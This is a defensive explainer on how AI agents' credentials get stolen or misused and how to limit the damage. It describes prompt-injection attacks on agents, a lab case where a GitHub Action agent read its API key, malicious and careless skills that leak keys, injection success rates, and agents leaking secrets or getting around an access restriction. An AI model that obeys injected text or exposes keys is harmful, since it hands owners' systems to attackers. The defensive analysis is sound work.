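# Credentials held by AI agents: how they are stolen or misused, and how to limit the damage

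## What agents, credentials and lateral movement are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or paying a refund, and carries them out through tools. Most of the systems behind those tools accept requests only from known callers, so the agent needs credentials. A credential, or key, is any secret or token that proves to a system that a caller is allowed to act. Agents often hold several, and many are long-lived keys, which work for months or years, or until someone revokes them.

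Attackers were stealing credentials from software long before language models existed. AI agents add a new risk because they decide how to use their credentials by reading text, some of it written by strangers. Someone who steals an agent's credential, or steers the agent while it holds one, can get into systems that would otherwise refuse them. The agent's reach is everything an attacker can get to from the compromised agent, directly or through other credentials found along the way.

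### One tool call, step by step

In this invented example, an online lamp shop has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders in the shop's database and pays refunds through an outside payment service. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken.

The shop's own software sends the email to the model, together with a list of tools and the inputs that each one expects. The model answers with a structured request: the name of the refund tool, an order number, an amount. No money has moved yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It receives the description of a tool and, later, the result; the code in between is usually the developer's. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs that code on its own servers.)

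Next the shop's software takes the order number and the amount, builds a request to the payment service and attaches the shop's key. The key's location depends on the set-up. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources, makes authorization optional. Under the protocol, tool servers that run locally, alongside the agent, should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The key is then a line of text close to the agent.

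The payment service then checks that the key is genuine, that it is still valid, and that its scope (the set of operations and data that a credential permits) includes refunds. In OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, the server validates the token "and if valid, serves the request" (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). A careful payment service may also refuse a refund larger than the original payment. But it cannot check why the agent requested the refund, because a refund for a broken lamp and one that a swindler talked the agent into arrive as the same request with the same key.

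The result goes back to the model, which may ask for another tool, and the loop runs until it stops asking.

The agent is the model plus the software around it, and in this design the software holds the key. The key doesn't need to be in the model's input, but it may end up there if a developer has pasted it into the model's instructions, or if the agent has a tool for running commands and opens the file that stores the key.

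### The kinds of key

A password is a secret that a person types to log in. An API key does the same job for a program, which sends the key with each request or uses it to sign the request. Amazon's cloud access keys are used for signing. *Service account keys aren’t like AWS access keys* (2022) explains that both sides know the same secret, and the program uses it to compute a code that the service can check. A private signing key is instead paired with a public key. The program signs with the private key and the service checks the signature with the public one, so the service never needs the secret. A thief who copies either an API key or a private signing key can act as its owner.

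A service account is an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. Microsoft's version is called a service principal. The account itself is not a secret; software authenticates as the account with a signing key, or with tokens that the cloud provider supplies to a machine once an administrator has attached the account to it. Google Cloud advises customers to limit a service account's privileges, as they would a user's, and to protect the account as a resource.

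Before OAuth, people let an outside application into an account by giving it their password. According to Hardt, the application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far broader access than it needed. The owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which shut out every other application as well. With OAuth, the owner approves a grant, which is permission for one application to act in another. An authorization server then issues an access token, a string with a set scope and lifetime, which the application presents instead of the password. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the application sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token when the old one expires.

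| Credential | Who issues it | How long it usually lives | Is possession enough to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user or an administrator sets it | Until someone changes it | Often not: many services ask for a second proof |
| API key | The service that it opens | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | Usually yes |
| OAuth access token | An authorization server, usually after the owner approves | Minutes to hours | Yes, unless the server has tied it to a private key |
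| OAuth refresh token | The same authorization server | Days to months, or until someone revokes it | Sometimes: an application with its own secret must show that too |
| Private signing key | The cloud provider, or a customer who makes the pair and uploads the public half | Often until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Service account | An administrator creates it | Until someone deletes it | No: it is an identity, and software needs a key or token to use it |

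In a discussion of theft, it makes more sense to count tokens as credentials, because a bearer token works for whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity. Google Cloud's general guide to authentication uses "credential" more narrowly and excludes tokens, which it compares to the hotel key a guest receives after showing the proper documents. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies an alternative to bearer tokens in which the server ties the token to a private key and the application signs a fresh proof for every request. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

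### Lateral movement, with no AI involved

Lateral movement means going from one compromised system or account to others. MITRE, the American non-profit behind a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that intruders often have to explore a network and pass through several systems and accounts to reach their target. Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions than one started with. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists local administrator rights as one example of such permissions.

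Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* describes how an intruder can move to a second account and gain its permissions in one step. Suppose the intruder has got into a company's network through an ordinary employee's account. That account cannot open the customer database, but it can read a shared folder where somebody has left a service account's key file. The intruder uses the file to sign in as the service account, which has permission to open the database.

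The intruder did not have to break any software. A second factor might have stopped someone with a stolen password, but service accounts face no extra check at sign-in. The logs show only the service account's name, and MITRE warns that an attacker who uses legitimate credentials with a system's ordinary tools may be harder to notice. Storing the key in a shared folder went against Google's advice to consider a key as valuable as whatever it opens.

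Agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them valuable targets, according to the *Lateral Movement* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems.

### Hardy's compiler

The intruder in that scenario had to get hold of a key, but someone can also benefit from a permission they don't hold. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

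Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. The engineers kept these in a file in the system's own directory and gave the compiler permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

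The user never had permission to access that file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It got some of its authority from the user who ran it and some from the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for a given file.

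The obvious fixes are inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse all writes to the system directory, because some users may have good reason to write there. Blocking the billing file by name protects only that file, and someone must extend the block whenever a new sensitive file appears. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications turned out to need more than two, and permissions over things other than files needed a separate mechanism.

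*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a program on a Unix system opens a file, it supplies only the file's name, and the system allows or refuses the request based on whose permissions the program runs with. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for the right people. A program that relies on ambient authority cannot make a request on a customer's behalf, so it cannot keep the customer's requests separate from its own.

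Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one specific object and carries the permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name. The compiler writes its statistics with a separate capability, which it received from the company. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, and so can't make it write output there using the compiler's own permission.

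This makes safe deputies possible but does not guarantee them. Miller and colleagues observe that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works, so it has to keep track of what each one is for. They also explain how an owner can revoke a capability, which an old objection held was impossible. The owner gives out access to a forwarder, which passes requests on to the real object, and later switches the forwarder off. An agent's owner can cut off access in a similar way with a credential broker, a service outside the model that attaches the key to approved requests so that the agent never holds it.

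An API key is like a capability in that holding it is usually enough to gain access. But a key typically covers a whole class of objects, such as every order in the shop, so the caller still has to name the target separately, with an order number that anyone can type. A key is also ordinary text and can be copied anywhere text can go. Most of the capability systems that Miller and colleagues discuss keep capabilities separate from data so that a program cannot copy one into a message, but most software that runs agents has no such barrier.

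### A deputy that reads

The invented shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the shop's credentials and takes requests from customers who don't have them. Suppose a customer sends somebody else's order number, and the agent looks it up and replies with a stranger's address. This is the same problem Hardy described, and a version of Hardy's remedy deals with it. The software identifies the customer from the login and gives the agent a lookup tool that can open only that customer's orders.

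An outsider can influence more of what an agent does than Tymshare's user could with the compiler. The user could choose a file name, but the compiler's code determined everything that happened to it afterwards. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls as one run of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an outsider's instructions in text the model will read, to make the model follow them. When it succeeds, the outsider chooses which tool runs as well as what it runs on.

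Web programmers once faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the database executes them. The fix is the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the user's input separate so that the database can never mistake one for the other. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no basis for a similar fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The article therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classical confused deputy, which engineers can fix.

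That is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof that no fix will ever exist. David C accepts that marking outside text as data can make attacks harder. The resulting advice is to assume that an attacker can do the worst that the agent's tools allow, and to use ordinary code, not the model, to restrict what they allow. This advice is sound even if the judgement turns out to be too pessimistic.

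Capabilities are still partly useful under this assumption. An agent that can open only one customer's orders cannot leak another's, whatever it reads. But a safe deputy must also use each permission only for its intended purpose, and a model cannot be relied on to do that while an outsider's text sits beside its instructions. If an agent has one customer's order history and a tool that emails any address, both for good reasons, an injected instruction can make it email the history to an attacker. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the invented shop, an agent reading a customer's email could then do only what that customer could do alone.

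### Four cases to keep apart

*A thief copies the key.* The attacker no longer needs the agent and can use the key from any machine at any time. The thief goes straight to the payment service, so the limits that the shop's software placed on its tools do not apply. The only remaining limits are the key's scope and the time until it expires or someone revokes it. Tying the token to a private key helps, unless the thief also got the private key.

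*An outsider steers the agent without taking the key.* Every request comes from the shop's own server with a valid key, so tying the token to a private key does not stop the attack. Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in browser applications, where hostile code running inside the application can have it sign anything, and they think there is most likely no feasible defence at that level. However, this attacker can use only the agent's tools. If the refund tool has a 50-dollar limit, the steered agent is bound by it, while a thief with the payment key may not be. This protection is lost if one of the tools can read out the key, because the attacker can then steal it.

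*The agent misuses a key with no attacker present.* The invented shop's manager asks the agent to clear a backlog of complaints, and it refunds all of them, including those that customers had withdrawn. A filter for hostile text doesn't help because there is no hostile text to find. A cap on refunds works as it did against the outsider, because it applies regardless of why the model made the request.

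*An intruder breaks into a vendor that stores many customers' keys.* The shop may rent its support agent from another company and approve OAuth grants for its mailbox and its order system. The vendor stores tokens for this shop and perhaps for thousands of others, and one break-in can expose them all. OAuth prevents the worst of what Hardt described, because the intruder gets the scope of the grant and not the password, and the shop can revoke that one grant. But the theft happens on servers that the shop cannot inspect, and the shop may first learn of it from the vendor. A stolen refresh token may also be useless without the application's own secret, but the intruder could take both if the vendor kept them in the same place.

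## List the keys an agent holds and ask why each is so broad

The damage in any of those cases depends on which keys the agent holds and what they give access to. Securing an agent therefore starts with listing its keys and justifying everything each one permits.

The invented lamp shop has 200,000 customers, and its support agent handles 500 tickets a day. The agent holds five keys: an OAuth grant for the helpdesk where tickets arrive, a password that opens the whole database, a payment key that can refund any past charge, a token for the staff's team chat, and a deployment token that can publish new code to the shop's servers. The developer who set the agent up left the deployment token behind. Nobody at the shop regularly checks what the agent does, so the example assumes that misuse goes unnoticed for 21 days, during which the agent handles 10,500 tickets.

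### What to record about each key

The inventory needs to record each key's owner, issuer, scope, expiry, storage place and last use, and how to revoke it. For the invented shop, it might look like this.

| Key | Owner | Issuer | Scope | Expiry | Storage place | Last use | How to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk grant | Head of support | Helpdesk provider | Read and answer all tickets | None for the grant; one hour for each access token | The agent's token store | Today | Withdraw the grant in the helpdesk's settings |
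| Database password | Lead developer | The shop's own database | Read, change and delete everything | None | Environment variable | Today | Change it, then update every program that uses it |
| Payment key | Finance manager | Payment service | Refund any past charge | None | Environment variable | Today | Delete it in the payment service's settings |
| Team chat token | Nobody | Chat provider | Read and post in every channel | None | Tool settings file | Yesterday | Remove the agent's app from the chat |
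| Deployment token | A developer who has left | Code-hosting service | Publish code to the shop's servers | None | Old configuration file | Eight months ago | An administrator deletes it |

The owner is the person who can say whether the agent still needs the key. Two of the shop's keys have no owner, so nobody feels entitled to delete them.

Each key's scope has to come from the issuer's settings, because the agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what the key allows. The shop's agent has only ever refunded broken lamps, yet its payment key can refund any of the shop's charges. The date of last use should also come from the issuer, because the agent's own logs won't record a thief using a copied key from another machine.

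The inventory should list what else would stop working if each key were revoked, so that nobody has to find out during a theft. If the shop's website uses the same database password as the agent, changing the password will take the website down until someone updates it there.

The list should identify each key by a name or its last few characters, because a document containing all five full keys would be more useful to a thief than any one of them.

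### Where to look

The list should draw on two searches. The first covers every place where the agent or its tools could find a key. The second covers the services the agent uses, most of which can show their active keys, tokens and grants. If a service lists a key that nobody can find on the shop's side, either some program is using it in a place nobody has searched, or it is left over from an old project.

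The comparison needs repeating because people keep adding agents and keys. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a trusted registry of agents. The owner periodically checks the registry against the agents actually running, and systems refuse any agent or key not in the registry.

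On the agent's side, the search starts with configuration files and environment variables, then moves to tool settings, including the files that set which MCP servers an agent uses. A security professional writing for ironPeak found database passwords and API keys in a coding assistant's settings file. The assistant had saved every command the writer approved, including any secrets in it, and the writer had then committed the file to a code repository.

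Chat history may contain keys that people pasted in to get a task done, and logs may contain them if the software records full requests. GitGuardian's *AI Agent Security*, a product page from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, names another possible location: shell history, the record of commands typed on a computer.

An agent can have access without a key stored in any file. For example, an agent that controls a browser where an employee has already logged in to a site can do whatever that employee can do there. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 that tells organisations to count these authenticated sessions as well as API keys, OAuth grants and SSH keys (which open a command line on a remote server), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

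A company with hundreds of agents cannot check them all at once. An article from the publisher O'Reilly suggests reviewing agents connected to production databases, sensitive data and secrets. It also recommends looking closely at any agent that reads untrusted content and can send data outside the company or use a privileged tool. The shop's agent fits both descriptions.

An ordinary scanning program running on the company's own machines is safer for this search than an AI assistant, which usually sends what it reads to the model's provider. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a leak by an AI agent that NordLayer, a security company, observed with its monitoring product, AI Scout.

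A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the one access token it needed, for the code-hosting service GitLab. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. Later, working on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Its output acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the keys.

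No attacker took part, and TechRadar mentions no theft as a result. The account comes from a vendor whose product detects this kind of thing, and one case cannot show how common it is. But the mechanism is ordinary. The assistant needed one token and got everything else in the file because it was all stored together. The inventory should therefore note what else is in the same file as each key. The shop's database password and payment key are both environment variables, so a tool that can list one can list the other.

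### How many keys end up in public code

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. (GitHub is a site where developers store and share code, and a commit is a saved set of changes.) More than 1.2 million of the secrets were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

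The count covers only keys in public code, so it leaves out private repositories, laptops and chat, where an agent's keys are more likely to be. It also doesn't show how many of the exposed keys still worked. SC Media reports that GitGuardian found a separate set of about 80,000 secrets on self-hosted GitLab and Docker systems that their owners had accidentally opened to the internet. About 10,000 of those secrets were valid. According to the NHI Management Group, a researcher named Marshall searched about 5.6 million public GitLab repositories and found 17,430 keys that a scanner verified as live. Some of the live keys dated from 2009.

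HackerNoob Tips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates* puts the number of public commits in 2025 at 1.94 billion, up 43%, while leaks rose 34%. If those figures are right, the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6%. But leaked keys for AI services grew nearly twice as fast as commits.

Those 1.2 million keys are for AI services, not all the keys that agents held, so the shop's database password would not be among them if it had leaked. GitGuardian's research on MCP comes closer to counting agents' keys. It found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Nearly 20% were Google API keys, and another 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL, a common database, which often include the password. According to Help Net Security, the secrets end up in these files because developers copy sample configurations with the key written straight into a local file.

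GitGuardian also found that commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as co-author leaked secrets at about twice the baseline rate for public GitHub. This association does not show that the assistant wrote the keys into the code, because the developer may have pasted them. People may also use assistants more for new projects that connect many services, and such projects have more keys to leak. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the baseline as the rate for human developers, but public GitHub presumably includes other AI-assisted work.

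Help Net Security attributes the doubling to speed, since developers now commit working prototypes before anyone has decided where to keep the keys. More code would raise the total number of leaks but would not by itself double the rate, though larger or more hurried commits might. The finding is about how people write software with an assistant, so it can't be applied to a support agent that is already running.

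### Why the keys are so broad

A key can be broad in what it opens and in how long it works. Standing access stays on even when the agent has no task that needs it. A key with standing access can still have a narrow scope.

A developer who writes an ordinary program knows which requests it will make and can permit only those. An agent chooses its requests after reading a ticket, so its owner has to allow for whatever a ticket might require. Chris Hughes of the security firm Resilient Cyber makes this point in Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report*, noting that the makers of earlier automation knew exactly what it was for. This is a real technical constraint for a general-purpose assistant, but a much weaker one for a lamp shop's support agent, because most of its tickets concern late, broken or unwanted lamps. Even when tasks vary widely, the agent doesn't need every permission at once.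 The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend granting extra privileges for a sub-task and revoking them as soon as it ends.

The agent also works at night, when nobody is there to log in. In its explainer *AI agent attack vector*, Okta, which sells identity software, says that people authenticate for each session, while agents authenticate once and operate continuously. Unattended software does need a way to identify itself without a person's help, but this doesn't have to be a password that never expires, since a cloud provider's short-lived tokens also work unattended. Working at night is also no reason to give the agent access to more database tables.

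Some providers offer only broad scopes. Help Net Security notes that tokens for agent-building platforms often carry permissions for the whole account, including every service the customer has connected to it. The customer can't change this, so for them it is a technical limit, although the provider could design its product differently. The shop's payment key may have the same problem if the payment service offers a single refund permission that can't be restricted to recent orders. The shop would then have to enforce that restriction elsewhere or find another provider.

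People share their keys with agents because it is convenient. An employee's key covers everything in that employee's job, so the agent gets all of that access even if it has only one task. This can happen without anyone deciding it, because an agent started on a developer's computer may inherit whatever permissions are available there, as O'Reilly describes.

Sharing credentials also makes the logs less useful. Gerald Auger of Simply Cyber, another expert Delinea quotes, gives the example of an accountant called Carl who lets an agent use his credentials. A security team watching the network could then no longer tell Carl's actions from the agent's. A personal key can also bypass an existing restriction. TechRadar reports another incident that NordLayer observed, in which a company's official MCP connection did not let an assistant read the company's internal documentation. An employee asked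 whether a new API token would work instead, and it did.

The last cause is that narrower access takes more work to set up. Someone has to work out which tables the agent reads, create a database account limited to those, and add another table when an unusual ticket requires it, while the full password works immediately. In Delinea's survey, 74% of respondents reported moderate or high friction from access controls when deploying AI agents, and 90% reported at least some pressure on security teams to loosen controls for AI-driven automation.

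Owners may intend to tighten permissions later, but Okta says that broad access granted during development rarely shrinks once a system is stable. The shop's deployment token kept its broad access this way. Setting up narrow access takes time and money, and a small shop may have little of either, but that doesn't make broad access technically necessary.

### Is standing access necessary?

Delinea, a vendor of tools for controlling access, including temporary access, commissioned the pollster Censuswide to survey 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of them using or piloting AI. 74% said that standing access for AI agents and other non-human identities was necessary to meet uptime expectations, and 59% said that they lacked viable alternatives. But 73% also agreed that standing access increases risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% consider standing access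 both necessary and risky.

The survey measured what respondents believe and did not test whether their systems would fail without standing access. Other answers suggest that many of them keep it because they worry that removing it would disrupt systems or slow work. When asked for the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access, respondents most often chose concerns about performance or reliability (25%), followed by business expectations for speed (18%). Only 15% chose a lack of alternatives.

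Some organisations already use the alternatives. 17% reported using just-in-time authorisation, which grants access when a task needs it, and 8% reported using ephemeral access, which lasts only briefly. Long-lived credentials were still the most common method, at 35%.

Auger gives the best defense of the 59%. He thinks ephemeral access is realistic for financial companies with a whole team working on identities, but that everyone else will have standing access for now and should count a complete inventory of it as a success. Standing access was also normal before agents came into use. CyberArk, another vendor, surveyed 500 American security practitioners in January 2026, and O'Reilly reports that 91% of them said at least half of their privileged access was always on. Only 1% had fully implemented just-in-time privileged access.

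Vendors do not always distinguish how long access lasts from how much it covers. In its main report, Delinea wrote that 68% of respondents said security teams often accept standing access under operational pressure. In a one-page summary for Australia, Delinea presented this as 68% who often give agents "blanket access to systems". Standing access stays in place continuously, but it can be limited to certain systems.

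The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. They also want organisations to replace static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and to use just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. Systems should check permission at every request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker exploits it.

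The agencies illustrate this with an imaginary support agent much like the shop's. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent keeps relying on old approvals, and the attacker then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds.

The British advice is similar but leaves more room for interpretation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asked in May 2026 for minimum access for the shortest time required, and for temporary credentials where possible. It also told organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent and who approves its access. The August advice asks for a separate identity for each agent and, where possible, short-lived credentials. DIGIT reports the wording as the "shortest viable lifetime", which an owner can interpret according to what its systems support.

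OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also addresses this problem. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, includes an entry called Identity and Privilege Abuse. The American standards institute NIST publishes guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a system verifies every request, even one from inside the network. The joint guidance tells organisations to bring their controls for agents into line with NIST's guidance.

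The agencies don't estimate the downsides of narrow access or how many incidents it prevents, so they don't answer the respondents who worry about reliability. They also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than many businesses will accept. This would rule out the shop's agent, since it handles customers' addresses and pays out money.

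Still, the survey and the guidance conflict less than the percentages suggest. Uptime is a reason to keep a key working at all hours, but not to let it delete every table in the database, and Delinea's respondents did not claim otherwise. An owner who still needs standing access can reduce the scope of each key.

The invented shop can delete the deployment token today, because the agent has never needed it to handle a ticket. The shop can limit the chat token to posting in one channel, if the chat provider offers that scope. The helpdesk grant has to cover all incoming tickets, since any customer may write in, but it may not need to cover years of closed ones. The database password is broad because nobody took the time to create a limited account. The payment key may already be as narrow as the payment service allows, but the finance manager should ask the provider before assuming so.

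## Find the ways an agent can be made to leak or misuse a key

After listing the keys an agent holds, the next step is to work out how each key could leave the agent, or how someone could get the agent to use it for them. The invented shop's support agent is exposed through four routes: the text it reads, the add-ons it runs, the packages its software depends on, and its own attempts to finish a task. Each route relies on a false assumption about the set-up, which the shop can check before an attacker does.

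### Instructions in a bug report

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to control some text that the agent will read. At the shop, anyone who knows the support address can supply such text.

In June 2026, Microsoft described how such text could make an agent expose a key. On GitHub, a project's owner can set up a workflow, a series of steps that runs automatically when, for example, a stranger reports a bug. The machine that runs these steps often receives keys, because the workflow may need them to publish software or call an outside service. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action lets a workflow run an AI agent that can read the bug report, look through the code and post a reply.

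Anthropic had anticipated hostile bug reports, so if people without write access to the project could trigger the workflow, the agent's tool for running commands ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the keys removed. But the tool for reading files ran in the agent's main process, which still had the keys among its environment variables. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers placed instructions in the kind of text that outsiders can submit, and the agent used the file-reading tool to retrieve the workflow's Anthropic API key. An attacker would then need a way to get the key out, and many workflows have one, such as permission to post comments.

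The mistake was to assume that removing the keys from one tool had removed them from the agent. Anyone checking an agent should therefore test every tool separately, including read-only ones.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by making the file-reading tool refuse to read certain sensitive system files. This protects only the files on the list, just as blocking Tymshare's billing file by name protects only that file. According to Microsoft, the key would not have been in the tool's environment if the tool had run in the same sandbox as the commands.

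A quick test can miss a flaw. The researchers first had a frontier model probe the set-up for an hour without the source code, and it found nothing useful. They discovered the flaw only after they gave a model the code and directed its work.

Microsoft demonstrated the key example in a lab, but its researchers also saw outsiders trying prompt injection on AI workflows in public projects. In one case, an outsider without permission to edit the files wrote text that led a bot with that permission to add hidden code to a copy of a documentation site. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have stolen session tokens from the site's visitors.

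Microsoft advises owners never to let one workflow combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or send data out. This principle is called the Agents Rule of Two.

### How often injection succeeds

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has a benchmark that measures how often an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads while doing another task. One version has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

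The July figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports most of them, and The Space Lab adds the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

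| Model | Results published (2026) | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | 94.3% |

The two sets of results may come from different attacks, so small differences between July and December mean little. In December, Claude models came close behind the two Gemini models. The figures count the instructions that models obeyed, not the keys they leaked.

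A low rate still matters when attackers can keep trying. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, but 2.0% of attackers succeeded when they had 15 attempts. Suppose ten people each send the invented shop 15 hostile emails, and each person has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, a single such attacker would probably succeed.

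This arithmetic doesn't apply to repeated attempts by one attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's attack success rate as 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some defences evidently hold however often the attacker tries.

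Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once, or 57.1% with safeguards. An owner should look for a test that resembles the agent's own work, but may not find one. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that they did not report injection in a common way.

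### Will better models be enough?

Progress against injection has been fast. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Opus 5, released four months later, cut its predecessor's attack success rate on the benchmark by more than half. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If rates keep falling, successful injections might become too rare to justify redesigning every agent.

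However, the browser test result depended on two filters outside the model. One scanned incoming content for hidden instructions, and the other blocked dangerous actions. Without these filters, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time, according to The Decoder. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Security specialists disagree about whether prompt injection can be eliminated. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argued that it can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter replied that the research behind the claim of impossibility was about users who persuade a model to break its rules, not text planted by outsiders.

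According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, researchers at Cisco tested 15 models in conversations where the attacker could rephrase a refused request and try again. Success rates ranged from about 8% to 88%, and the researchers concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Most of the evidence concerns persuasion in conversation rather than hidden text, and the models are no longer the newest. It is still relevant to the shop, because a swindler can answer the agent's emails as often as he likes.

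The case for architecture is stronger for keys. A better model makes a successful attack less likely, but it does not reduce what the attacker gets. If the payment key can refund every past charge, a single successful attack can still refund them all. An owner may also switch to a cheaper model, and the table shows how much protection that could remove without any change to the agent's code.

Architecture also has limits, because the shop's agent must be able to pay some refunds, and a customer can always try to talk it into refunding a lamp that never broke. Whether that works depends on the model's judgement, so a good model is still worth paying for.

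### Add-ons that print keys

A skill is a set of written instructions, usually with scripts, that a user adds to an agent so it can do a particular task. The scripts often run with all of the agent's access. Some skills are malicious, but a carelessly written one can also expose a key.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured how common both kinds are. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on a marketplace called SkillsMP. They searched the sample for signs of credentials, then checked whether the surrounding text or code handled them in a risky way, such as by sending them to a log or over a network. This left 3,156 candidates.

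The researchers ran each candidate skill with a Claude Code agent in an isolated container stocked with fake keys, each carrying a unique marker so they could trace where it went. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in content the skill would process. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. Many of these had good reason to send a key somewhere, because a skill that uses an outside service has to log in to it, and the reviewers cleared 907 of them.

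The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The reviewers judged that 437 did so through carelessness and 83 were malicious. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had about 5,200 leaking skills, about 830 of them malicious. The true number may be higher, since the code analysis could not follow a key from one variable to another.

The carelessly written skills contained 1,371 vulnerabilities, and 1,007 of them, or 73.5%, came from debug logging. While testing a script, programmers often make it print the values it is working with, including keys, and then forget to remove the print statements. This does little harm on the programmer's own computer, where nobody else sees the output. But an agent's software adds whatever a script prints to the model's input, so anyone who can steer the model can ask it for the key. One skill for Google Workspace printed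 both the access token and the refresh token.

So a programmer can't assume that printed output is private once an agent runs the script. This can expose a key even if the example shop's own software is careful. Suppose the shop's developer installs a skill that formats refund reports, and a forgotten line in it prints the payment key. The skill then puts the key into the model's input, where the shop had been careful not to put it, and a customer could ask for it by email.

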